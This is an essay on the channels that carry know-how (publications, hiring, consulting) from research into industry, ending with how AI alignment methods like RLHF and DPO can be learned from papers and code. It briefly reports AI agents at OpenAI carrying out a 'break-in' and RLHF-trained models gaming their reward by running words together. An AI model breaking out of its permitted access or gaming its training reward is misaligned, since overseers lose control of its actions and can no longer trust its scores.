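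*Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D* (Walsh, 2001) reports that 29 percent of American manufacturing used findings from university research, 22 percent used new instruments and techniques, and 8 percent used prototypes. Findings are probably the easiest of these to convey in print, which may be partly why publications did so well.

The drug industry was the exception, because its managers also relied heavily on patents and licenses, which managers elsewhere rated low. INFORMS's *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study* (2002) attributes this partly to patents protecting drugs better than any other manufactured product, and adds that drug start-ups have unusually close ties to public research. Walsh warned that "you cannot generalize from findings of this one sector." The warning applies to much of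 the evidence for people as a channel of technology transfer, since the studies of star scientists in biotechnology and of scientists who died all come from the life sciences.

### What the ranking leaves open

Managers who rated one channel highly tended to rate others highly too. Walsh gives the example of someone who reads a paper and then arranges to meet the professor who wrote it. So the 41 percent includes laboratories that needed both the paper and a conversation, and nobody knows how many managed with the paper alone. The builders of the TEA laser could truthfully have called the early articles important, though none of them got a laser working from written sources alone.

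Managers can also rate only what they notice. A paper is easy to notice because it has a title and a date, but a new chemist's knowledge turns up as good suggestions in meetings, and after a few years nobody thinks of it as coming from a university. The survey's category for hiring covers only recent graduates. If a firm hired a scientist in 1980 and she spent 1993 explaining university papers to her colleagues, her work would have raised the rating for publications but not the rating for hiring. Walsh acknowledged a related limitation, that the survey measured the effects of the flow of public research and not of the stock built up over the years.

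The percentages measure how many managers found a channel useful, not how useful each of them found it. A channel that few firms use can still matter a lot to them. For example, Adams, Chiang and Jensen (2000) argue in *The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research* that the joint research agreements some firms sign with federal laboratories may benefit those firms more than other contacts with public researchers do, because both sides commit money and effort.

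Most industrial projects are also fairly ordinary. Few of the managers surveyed in 1994 were probably using a technique that only a handful of people in the world had mastered, as the first gene-splicing firms were in 1976. If hiring is vital in such cases but only mildly useful otherwise, it will get a low rating in a survey of all manufacturing. A firm trying to acquire a brand-new technique should therefore not rely much on the average rating.

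The managers rated only the routes from public research, which was not their main source of ideas. Ninety percent listed customers as a source of new projects, and 74 percent listed their own manufacturing operations.

### What professors reported

Professors rank the channels differently. In *Putting Patents in Context*, Agrawal and Henderson (2002) studied mechanical and electrical engineering professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), most of whom never patented anything. They asked 68 of these professors to estimate how much of the knowledge that passed from their laboratories to industry went through each channel. On average, the professors attributed about a quarter to consulting, a little under a fifth to publications, about 17 percent to companies recruiting their students, and only about 7 percent to patents and licenses.

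Publications and hiring are nearly equal here. This differs from the managers' ranking partly because the professors were dividing up a total, whereas the managers could rate every channel as important. The professors also have the opposite blind spot. They know which companies pay them for advice and where their students went to work, but they seldom hear from strangers who read and use their papers. And MIT engineers probably do more consulting than most academics.

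Agrawal and Henderson also found that the companies citing MIT's papers were generally not the ones citing its patents. The channels may therefore reach different companies. If they do, an overall ranking of the channels doesn't help much in reaching a particular company.

### Who can read the papers

Anyone can obtain a published paper, but a firm can use it only if somebody there understands it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge, which they called absorptive capacity, depends largely on what its employees already know about related subjects. They also argued that firms build this capacity partly as a by-product of their own research. A company laboratory may therefore be worth its cost even if it never makes a major discovery, provided it helps the company use discoveries made elsewhere.

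Cockburn and Henderson (1997), in *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research*, studied drug companies' ties to publicly funded researchers. They traced the history of 21 significant drugs, interviewed senior managers and scientists, and counted the papers that company scientists had written with publicly funded researchers. Companies that wrote more of these papers got a larger number of important patents per research dollar. Maintaining these ties was expensive because the companies had to do basic research themselves and adopt suitable internal incentives.

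This is only a correlation, and the companies with more connections were also organized differently internally. A well-run company might both encourage its scientists to publish with academics and choose its drug projects better, without the publishing causing the better choices.

Evidence on timing also supports absorptive capacity. *First-mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science* (Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi, 2023) found that companies that do scientific research are more likely to be the first to use a public scientific finding. The first users earned more, partly because they could get broader patents. On average, though, companies earned little from using public science, especially in crowded fields, as we would expect when competitors can easily get the same knowledge. So a manager can truthfully say that publications were important to a project even if they gave the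 company no advantage over its rivals.

The history of corporate laboratories fits the theory less well. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) reports that American companies began doing research when American universities were behind the world's scientific frontier. The companies therefore can't have built their first laboratories mainly to absorb those universities' discoveries, though the laboratories may have helped them follow European science.

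### Carriers and readers

A scientist can help the firm that hires her in two ways, and the same person can do both. As a carrier, she brings a method she already knows how to use, as when someone who has built a TEA laser joins a laboratory that hasn't. As a reader, she helps the firm use papers by people she has never met, because she can judge which results are worth trying and fill in steps the papers leave out.

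To bring in a new method through hiring, a firm needs someone who has worked with it, and there may be very few such people. Many more people have the training to learn the method from a publication, and the firm may already employ some of them. Experience with a particular method also becomes less valuable once good instructions for it exist. As more research is published, people who can learn from it become more valuable.

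Singh and Agrawal's study of hired inventors is about carriers, since they counted citations to the recruits' own earlier patents. To measure the value of readers, a researcher would have to check whether the firm also made more use of other people's work in the recruit's field. One study in the thesis *External Knowledge Sourcing and Firm Innovation* comes fairly close to this, finding that firms that recruited recent graduates or former university scientists were more likely to collaborate with universities. Firms already dominated by scientists had less to gain, presumably because a firm's first reader lets it use a literature that nobody there could use before, and the fiftieth adds much less. However, the firms may have hired these people because they were already planning to work with a university.

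### A test using federal budgets

Surveys depend on what people notice and remember. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, instead used records of 3,372 publicly traded American companies from 1986 to 2015 to study how each company responded when public science in its areas produced more papers, PhD graduates or university patents.

Companies surrounded by more of all three patent more, but a simple comparison would be misleading because a promising new technology attracts professors and companies at the same time. Arora and colleagues therefore used the makeup of congressional subcommittees to find changes in university science unrelated to how promising the technology was. Federal agencies fund much university research, and these subcommittees draft the agencies' budgets. The budgets tend to be larger when a subcommittee has more Democrats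 or a slimmer majority, perhaps because a slim majority has to fund more of the other party's priorities.

The researchers used the makeup of the subcommittees to predict each agency's research budget. They traced the predicted money to the scientific fields each agency supports, then to the companies working in those fields. For example, an election might change the subcommittee responsible for an agency that funds materials science, raising the agency's budget. If a materials company then patents more relative to a biology company, the extra university research is a likely reason, since neither company's prospects decided the election.

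The table shows the estimated response to an increase of one standard deviation, which measures how much the companies in the study typically differed.

| What increased | Company patents | Company papers | Distinguished scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant PhD graduates | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| Relevant publications | No clear effect | No clear effect | Very small increase |

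These are responses to very large changes, since one standard deviation is about 9,700 relevant PhD graduates and the average company had about 6,400 in a five-year period. A 10 percent increase in relevant graduates led to roughly 3 percent more patents. The researchers suspect that university patents reduced companies' own inventing because start-ups used those patents to compete with established firms.

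Arora and colleagues concluded in 2023 that university knowledge affects established firms only when it is embodied in inventions or in people with PhDs. That seems to contradict the managers, who rated publications first.

### How far the budget study goes

The PhD result is weaker evidence than it looks that people carry methods into companies. Arora and colleagues counted relevant dissertations, not the people each company hired. More graduates make researchers cheaper and easier to find, which is how graduates help companies in the study's own model. A company that can afford more researchers will probably patent more even if none of them brings a method new to the company.

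One of the study's examples shows how the same work can reach companies through both hiring and publication. Arifur Rahman finished a PhD at MIT in December 2000 on the connections inside integrated circuits. The chipmaker Lattice hired him in 2001, and he produced patents there and later at companies including Intel. A paper based on his dissertation came out the same year Lattice hired him, and more than a hundred patents have cited it, including patents belonging to IBM, Seagate and Texas Instruments. If those citations reflect real use, the paper also carried his know-how to other companies.

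The null result for publications depends partly on a crude measure of relevance, which can hide a real effect. The researchers matched dissertations to companies by comparing the text with the companies' patents. For publications, they used the share of each company's own recent papers in each of 25 broad fields, such as chemistry. A company with no recent papers therefore counted as having no relevant publications to read, and this was true of at least half the observations.

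Two of the researchers' checks partly answer this objection. The result was the same when they looked only at companies that published, and more PhDs still led to more patents when they sorted dissertations into the same broad fields. But in the second check, and in another that counted only dissertations whose published versions had been cited in patents, publications also had a small positive effect. A 10 percent increase in relevant publications led to about 0.5 or 0.6 percent more company patents, roughly a seventh of the effect of the same increase in PhDs. The safer conclusion is therefore that publications had much less effect than PhDs, not that they had none.

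Reviewers disagree about the budget method. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer objects that the study does not identify the effects well, partly because companies' exposure to each field isn't random. A company in biology differs from one in materials science in many ways besides which agency funds the professors in its field, and some of these differences could affect its growth. Bournakis (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D"*, thinks the study's extensive checks support a causal reading, but asks whether the method has clear advantages over a difference-in-differences design.

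The study also leaves out start-ups. It found that additional publications slightly lowered the market value of established companies, and the researchers suggest that start-ups may have been better placed to use the new knowledge. If so, the companies using the papers were outside the sample.

*The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, a revised version that *Management Science* had accepted by April 2026, reaches more cautious conclusions. Arora and his coauthors report that publications get little direct response from companies at the time, on average, but that the response varies a lot and is stronger in the life sciences and among companies near the technological frontier. This finding doesn't rule out a later response, because a paper may take ten years to become useful to industry.

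### Other recent evidence

Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, studied American universities after the military made large cuts to its support for them in the 1970s. Young scientists who had depended on this money were more likely than their peers to leave universities. Many went to industry, and some became more likely to patent. But universities in the affected fields also trained fewer PhDs and produced less research, and science-based innovation in the related technologies seems to have fallen overall. Industry gained some scientists who brought knowledge with them but lost future graduates and papers. The study doesn't show whether losing the graduates or losing the papers did more harm.

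De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, give more support to publications. They found that American public research raises growth abroad, mostly in countries outside the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies. Civilian research accounts for most of the effect, and defense research for much less. They think the pattern best fits knowledge spreading through open scientific publications, trade in equipment, and poorer countries skipping older technologies. Foreign students who trained in the United States and went home could also explain some of the effect.

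Firms also seem to benefit from public research in ways that a count of their own patents might miss. *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre, 2024) estimates that a 1 percent fall in the spillovers American firms receive from public research slows their productivity growth by 0.03 to 0.08 percent.

Publications may have become less useful because they have fewer readers. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) found that patents cite novel science less than they used to, and that the drop is correlated with large firms withdrawing from scientific research, especially in the physical sciences. We would expect this if firms had dismissed the people who could understand new papers. But patent citations are an unreliable measure of learning, and firms may have stopped doing research in fields that were becoming less useful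 to them anyway.

### When each route matters

*Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited* (Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari, 2026) reviews the field and concludes that academic research clearly benefits the economy on average, but that researchers know less about why it succeeds in some contexts and fails in others. No single study has compared papers and people at different stages of a technology. Still, most of the results are consistent once we account for the technology's age, what has to be transferred and who is receiving it.

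People matter most early on, when few have mastered a technique. In biotechnology, the link between star scientists and new firms almost disappeared after 1985, as the skill spread. The managers in the Carnegie Mellon Survey were mostly working on technologies long past this early stage.

Publications also convey results more easily than skills. Doctors could learn from an article that a cancer drug worked, but the laser builders needed personal contact as well as articles. Managers who mostly used findings would rate publications highly, even if the minority who needed a new technique had to visit someone to learn it.

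The influence of public research also depends on who receives it. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh found that it influenced large firms and start-ups disproportionately. Large firms can usually afford scientists who read the literature, and a start-up may have a professor among its founders. A company with neither may be able to use the research only after someone else has turned it into a finished product.

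Arora and colleagues found that when relevant PhDs became more plentiful, companies at the technological frontier increased their patents, papers and scientific staff more than other companies did. According to the 2026 version, these companies also respond most to publications. If a company hires many researchers, that is therefore poor evidence that it needed to hire them to use their work.

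## What decides whether a move carries know-how

A company can hire an expert and learn little from her. Her new colleagues may already know what she knows, or her success may have depended on people and data she left behind. She may also have signed a contract that forbids her to share the most useful part of her knowledge.

### The recruit's new job

*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) used the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones to study when a hiring firm builds on the knowledge of an engineer's former employer. A move was more likely to transfer knowledge under three conditions.

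- The hiring firm was less path dependent, meaning less committed to extending its own earlier work.
- The engineer's expertise was far from the firm's own.
- She worked outside the firm's core technologies.

Suppose a maker of memory chips hires two engineers from a rival, one to join its large memory group and the other to help start a display group. Based on these findings, the display engineer is more likely to bring in new know-how. The memory engineer may still be worth hiring, but mostly for the extra labor.

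This seems to conflict with absorptive capacity, which depends on what a firm's staff already know. But Singh and Agrawal found that much of the increased use of a recruit's ideas comes from the recruit herself, and in a new group with few colleagues she probably works on most of the relevant patents. The three conditions may therefore identify where a recruit is free to continue her old work, not necessarily where her colleagues learn the most from her.

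In *The diffusion of recruit knowledge and core technological change in organizations*, Jain finds that over time recruits can change a firm's core technology too. Jain recommends hiring people with long experience and knowledge unfamiliar to the firm, and having them work with its longest-serving scientists.

### What she leaves behind

Stock analysts ought to be able to take their skills anywhere. When American analysts changed banks in the 1980s and 1990s, most stayed in the New York area, covered the same industry and served the same clients. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street, 85 percent said an analyst's performance didn't depend on her bank.

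Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, studied 1,052 star analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They counted analysts as stars if money managers ranked them among the best in their industry in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual poll. Of the analysts who changed banks, 46 percent did poorly in the year after the move. Performance fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered five years later.

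The size of the fall depended on where the analyst went. The study compared the six biggest banks, which gave analysts far more resources, with the other 72.

| Move | Share of moves | Performance afterward |
|---|---|---|
| From a big bank to a smaller one | About 25% | Fell the most |
| Between banks with similar resources | 57% | Fell for two years, then matched that of analysts who had stayed put |
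| From a smaller bank to a big one | 18% | Often didn't fall, but didn't improve either |

One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information from a company. An assistant at Merrill could have gotten it in less than an hour.

Colleagues mattered as well. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) reports that stars who moved with members of their team showed no significant decline in performance, even in the long run, while the decline was especially large for those who moved alone. This fits the idea that some know-how belongs to a group, whose members know what to leave to each other. But the teammates may not account for the whole difference. A bank that hires a whole team has probably committed more money to the new business than one that hires a single analyst, and only some stars can persuade their colleagues to follow.

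Some of the average fall may have happened anyway. An analyst ranked first can only stay there or drop, and many may have changed banks at their peak. The differences between types of move are harder to explain this way, unless the analysts who went to smaller banks were already declining.

These results measure how well the recruit performs, but a firm that wants to learn a technique cares more about whether she can teach it. The magazine's voters judged analysts partly on accessibility and service, both of which depend on a bank's support staff. An analyst who moved to a smaller bank could therefore drop in the rankings even if her new colleagues learned a lot from her.

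### What happens to her colleagues

Her new colleagues don't seem to have learned much on balance, at least among analysts. IESE Business School describes research by Fabrizio Ferraro and Matteo Prato, who used the same magazine's rankings and found that hiring a star did not, overall, improve the performance of the analysts already at the firm. The star may have shared some know-how, but the firm also tended to shift resources to the star and away from lower-status colleagues.

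The evidence on inventors is more mixed. In *Two sides of the same coin*, Li, Cui and Li (2026) studied 2.56 million American patents from 1990 to 2015, treating the inventors listed on each patent as a team. They defined a star as someone in the top 5 percent of an industry over the previous five years for both the number of patents and the citations to them. About 22 percent of the teams included a star.

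Li and his coauthors measured a patent's impact by how often later patents cited it, and its novelty by how many of its pairs of technology codes were new to all of its inventors. The study added one to every count, and on that scale patents from teams with a star scored about 29 percent higher on impact and 21 percent lower on novelty. They suggest that stars rely on familiar solutions and have more reputation to lose from a failed experiment, but that their experience and standing help a team develop an idea and get others to use it.

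The novelty result is weaker than it looks because the measure is biased against experienced inventors. Stars by definition have many patents, so they have already used many combinations. Suppose a star and a beginner each patent an invention that combines lasers with surgery. If the star has combined them before, only the beginner's patent counts as novel, even if the two inventions are equally original.

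Teams with a star produced less novel work than teams without one, but the gap was smaller when members had often worked together. The study's coefficients suggest the gap narrowed because past collaboration went with lower novelty in teams without a star, not because it helped teams work better with one. In teams with a star, past collaboration made almost no difference to novelty. The star's advantage in impact was also slightly smaller in fast-growing fields, by about 3 percent in a field growing one standard deviation faster than average.

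The study compares teams with and without stars and doesn't follow anyone from one employer to another. It gives a reason to expect that a famous recruit will help a firm get more out of an existing line of research, and weak evidence that she will make the firm less willing to try other lines.

### Where AI workers come from

Online professional profiles now let researchers follow AI workers who never patent anything. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. They identified about 1.2 million AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for keywords, and examined 3,502 publicly traded companies, 2,189 of which had hired AI workers from other organizations.

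For each company, they calculated how much AI work its recruits' former employers did. For example, if a company hires three AI workers from a firm where 10 percent of the staff work on AI, and one from a firm where 2 percent do, its score is the weighted average, 8 percent. They then checked whether companies with higher scores had higher sales than others in their industry with similar capital, materials and staff.

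Doubling the score was associated with roughly a third of one percent more sales. The equivalent estimates for information technology workers in general are four to six times as large. But Wang and his coauthors describe AI spillovers as two to three times larger relative to each group's share of the workforce, which was about 0.2 percent for AI workers and 2 percent for information technology workers.

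Their main finding is that the gains came from hiring people from "flat and lean" firms. Lean firms had more employees whose jobs involved building prototypes or running controlled experiments, such as showing two versions of a web page to different users. Flat firms had few levels of management for their size. Once the analysis included either feature, the amount of AI work at the former employer no longer had a clear effect, and when it included both, only flatness had a clear effect. The researchers think workers at such firms take on broader roles and learn to make AI useful in practice, which they can then do elsewhere.

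But flatness is measured as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, with levels capped at 12. A corporation with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 40 employees and four levels scores 10. The corporation therefore counts as a thousand times flatter, although few people would describe it that way. The finding may largely mean that companies do better when they recruit from very large employers. That is close to what earlier studies found for information technology and the opposite of the researchers' interpretation.

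The study also compares different companies within an industry rather than each company with itself over time, so its result may arise because well-run companies attract recruits from better employers. Two methods meant to isolate cause and effect gave larger estimates in the same direction, and the researchers interpret only the direction.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compare companies with themselves over time in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. They mapped moves by AI workers between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They scored each company's position in the network, giving higher scores to companies that hired from other high-scoring companies. When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value (roughly, the market value of its shares plus its debt, minus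 its cash) was about 2.3 percent higher the next year, after accounting for the size of its AI workforce. The effect on earnings was smaller and less certain.

They also matched 136 companies whose network position had improved sharply with similar companies whose position hadn't. The first group became worth about 10 percent more, on average, over the following years. These companies also ended up employing more AI workers, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from where the recruits came from and how much came from having more of them.

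A rise in value may have nothing to do with know-how. The researchers point out that a company with good prospects attracts both skilled workers and investors, but they did not measure whether any knowledge moved. Job records list an employer, a title and dates, so they can't distinguish a recruit who taught colleagues a new technique from one who taught them nothing. They also omit people who advised the company without joining it.

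The studies also don't fully cover OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that matter most for alignment methods. Both companies were privately owned during the study periods, so Wang and colleagues could include them only as places that workers left, and Li and Zheng's network excludes them.

The network study does show that AI workers were spreading unevenly. In 2022, the 10 percent of companies that received the most AI workers accounted for 73 percent of all moves, up from 56 percent in 2010. If know-how travels with recruits, most of it was going to a small group of employers. But the companies at the center of the network changed more often than in other kinds of work. About 73 percent of the central American companies stayed central from one year to the next, compared with 91 percent in the network of other workers.

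### What a departing employee may take

Employers have several legal ways to keep know-how from leaving with an employee.

- *Non-compete clause*: she agrees not to join or start a competing business for a certain time after she leaves.
- *Confidentiality agreement*: she agrees not to reveal the employer's private information, but she can work wherever she likes.
- *Trade-secret claim*: the employer sues someone for taking or using valuable information that it has kept secret. It can do this even if she never signed a non-compete.

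Confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce because the old employer can't hear what a former employee tells her new colleagues. A non-compete avoids the problem by keeping her from working for a competitor. Employers sometimes argue that a non-compete is the only real protection, since she would inevitably disclose secrets while doing a similar job.

Tacit knowledge makes the boundary especially unclear, because an engineer can leave every document behind but can't forget which approaches failed. Publication removes some of the difficulty, because a published method is no longer a secret. Its author can explain it freely to a new employer, though her old employer may still object if she reveals unpublished details of how it made the method work on its own systems.

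*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) uses a change in Michigan law to measure what non-competes do. Michigan had refused to enforce them since 1905, but in March 1985 it repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while reforming its antitrust law. More than 20 pages of legislative analysis don't mention non-competes, and a Michigan lawyer recalled that the change came "really out of the blue." The repeal is unusually good for measuring their effect because it doesn't seem to have been a response to how often inventors were moving.

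The researchers used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in another state that didn't enforce non-competes. According to their 2008 draft, the rate at which Michigan inventors outside the car industry changed employers fell by 19.8 percent relative to inventors in the other states. Michigan's rate didn't fall in absolute terms, but moves were becoming more common in the other states. The published version, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), finds an effect in the same direction.

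The relative fall was larger for inventors who specialized in a narrow technology or whose work built mainly on their own firm's patents. A non-compete usually lists particular competitors, so a general programmer can find work in another industry, but every company that wants a speech recognition specialist may be on her list. Non-competes therefore most restrict the people whose know-how is hardest to find elsewhere.

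The Michigan study measured job changes but not what people learned from them. *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (2026), by Kate Reinmuth and Emma Rockall, examined both, using changes in many states' laws on noncompete agreements. Five years after a typical increase in enforceability, the share of inventors changing employers had fallen by 31 percent and corporate patenting by about 14 percent. In young technological fields, patenting fell by 32 percent. The paper also found that firms began to cite their own earlier patents more and other firms' patents less, as we would expect if recruits were bringing less knowledge with them.

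Some patents may instead be lost because inventors who can't leave are stuck in jobs that don't suit them. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that patents fell even though stricter enforcement of noncompetes encouraged firms to invest more in research, presumably because they worried less about losing researchers.

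These studies come closer than most to testing whether a change of employer matters, because the laws restrict job changes but not papers or conferences. However, they mainly concern people in industry. An engineer at one company usually can't advise a rival, so her know-how may reach the rival only if she changes jobs. A university scientist can often consult or do joint research instead, and Marx and his coauthors note that non-competes don't bind university employees. The results are therefore better evidence about how methods spread between AI developers than about how they reach developers from universities.

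### Where non-competes apply

California voids almost all non-competes, and its courts have refused to let employers avoid this by choosing another state's law in the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so a researcher there can generally leave one for the other, though she still has to keep the first company's secrets.

Some scholars credit the ban for Silicon Valley's high turnover. Computer industry workers do change jobs within their region more often in California than in other states, but the economists who found this could not rule out local culture as the reason. Michigan's accidental change to its law is better evidence that the law matters.

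In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission issued a nationwide rule, similar to California's, that would have banned nearly all non-competes between employers and workers, but courts blocked it. The commission stopped defending the rule on September 5, 2025 (according to the law firm Paul Weiss) and formally withdrew it on February 12, 2026 (according to the law firm Orrick, 2026). Whether a non-compete is valid therefore still depends on state law, although the commission continues to challenge individual employers whose clauses it considers unfair (Husch Blackwell).

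English judges were hostile to non-competes at first. In 1414 a clothmaker asked a court to stop a former dyer from working in the same town for six months, and the judge threatened to jail the clothmaker. Courts later enforced clauses that employees had accepted voluntarily, if the duration and area were reasonable. Many American states, including Michigan since 1987, use a similar test. According to a Michigan lawyer, even some employers there grew less fond of non-competes over time because the clauses also kept them from hiring other companies' staff.

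### Contracts and joint work

Confidentiality also limits what people can share while they keep their jobs. A researcher who works with another organization needs her employer's permission to tell it anything private, and she and her employer may disagree about what that permission covers.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute of this kind. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust", and that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what information was involved.

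The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The researchers feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the firings would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

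The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and one dispute can't show how often confidentiality prevents useful contact. But on either account, working with outsiders carried a risk that reading their papers would not have. If OpenAI is right, people whose work involved outside organizations shared things they had no right to share. If the researchers are right, a company can punish an employee for conversations she reasonably believed were part of her job. In both cases, a cautious colleague might now say less to outside researchers.

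Limits on what an AI developer's employees may disclose would make it harder to bring in outside methods as well as to let information out. A university researcher who has created a monitoring technique may need to know how the developer's systems work before she can help adapt it, and the employees can tell her only what they are allowed to. If she joins the company, it can show her the systems, but she may then be unable to tell her former colleagues what she learned.

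## How much of an alignment method can be learned without its authors

Limits on what people may tell each other would matter less if a developer could learn an outside method without talking to its authors. Some parts of a method are easier to learn this way than others. Suppose a university group trains a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. The group turns its idea into a training objective, the quantity that training tries to increase or reduce. It then collects examples, chooses dozens of settings, gets the software to run on its computers and decides whether the model has really improved. A developer adopting the method must also fit it into its own training process, which the group has probably never seen.

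### What carries each part

The table uses "tacit" in its strict sense, which excludes knowledge that is merely secret or unwritten. The entries are judgments, based mainly on the cases that follow.

| Part | What conveys it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | The paper | Very little |
| The training objective | The paper, with code to settle ambiguities | Unwritten details |
| The data and how people made it | A released data set and, in part, the paper | Secret data, unwritten instructions to the people who labeled it, and some tacit judgment on their part |
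| Tuning choices | Code and configuration files | Unwritten records of settings that failed, and a partly tacit sense of what to change when a run goes wrong |
| The computing setup | Code, in part | Unwritten workarounds for particular machines, and developers' own systems, which are secret |
| The judgment of whether it worked | Test software for the scores, experience for what they mean | A partly tacit sense of which good scores to distrust |
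| The fit with a developer's own training | Only experience inside the developer | Details that are secret from outsiders, and interactions that nobody knows about until someone tries |

Researchers who invent a method outside an AI company don't know how it will interact with the company's training either. The company can't get that knowledge just by hiring them, but once hired, they can help find it out.

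### Rebuilding a method from its paper and code

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually begins by training a model on examples written by people. A second model, the reward model, then scores the first model's answers, and a penalty keeps the first model from drifting too far from where it started.

In 2020 OpenAI researchers used this method to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, published the first open reproduction of how those results improved with model size. Other groups, including Anthropic, had already published their own work with the method by 2022. But the open-source community had found OpenAI's later pipeline, which trained models to follow instructions in general, hard to reproduce. Huang and colleagues say this is because small details can make training unstable, the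 results are hard to evaluate, and each attempt takes a long time. They chose to reproduce the summarization work partly because bad summaries are easy to recognize.

They had the 2020 paper, its data, some of OpenAI's code and one of its trained models to work from, and they listed 25 details that a working version needs. One concerns how a model learns to stop writing. Each example ends with a marker, and programmers add filler to short examples to make them all the same length. Many use the end marker as the filler. Because training ignores filler, it then ignores the real end marker too, and the model often keeps writing past the end of its summary.

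Another detail is a formula for the random starting values in part of the reward model. Huang and colleagues call the published formula a typo because it lacks a square root that appears in OpenAI's code. The discrepancy may only be a difference in notation. Mathematicians usually describe this kind of distribution by its variance, while programmers often use the square root of the variance, so if the paper meant the variance, its formula agrees with the code. Either way, a reader could easily choose the wrong values from the paper alone.

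Huang and colleagues had to guess at other details. OpenAI's paper reported a million rounds of practice, but the data set had only 116,722 posts, so they made "an educated guess" that OpenAI had used the posts repeatedly. They also suspected that OpenAI gave a fixed low score to any summary that never reached an end marker. OpenAI's researchers could presumably have answered both questions in an email, so this knowledge was unwritten but not tacit.

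Some of OpenAI's original work turned out to be unnecessary, like the precisely machined electrodes that some laser builders thought they needed. For each stage of training, OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. Huang and colleagues used one rate throughout, and their two larger models still outperformed the OpenAI model they had for comparison. The AI model they used as a judge chose their largest model's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time.

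Judging whether training had worked was probably the hardest skill to convey. Two runs of the smallest model earned higher rewards than the others, normally a good sign, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time. When the researchers read the summaries, they found that the model had begun running words together into long strings. Now that they have published this failure, a newcomer knows to look for it. Knowing which other high scores to distrust still takes experience, even on this task, which the researchers chose because failures are easy to see.

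### A method that fits in one equation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the same human comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their method, usually called DPO, starts from a known result about the older one. For any set of rewards, there is a formula for the model that best balances high reward against drift from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the model gives the reward:

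$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, which stays fixed. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages drift. The last term, $Z(x)$, is expensive to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the standard model of their choices uses only the difference between the two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels out. That leaves a loss function, a measure of error that training tries to reduce:

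$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\log g_w-\beta\log g_l)\big],\qquad g_w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)},\quad g_l=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The fractions $g_w$ and $g_l$ compare how likely that model is to give each answer with how likely the starting model was. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons in the data.

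Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, the model is identical to the starting model, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have the most influence on the next step.

A programmer can implement DPO from the paper because each comparison requires only four probabilities, one for each of the two answers under each of the two models, and standard software already calculates them. The older method typically keeps three or four models in memory and has to generate new answers throughout training, which gives a programmer many more places to make a mistake. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

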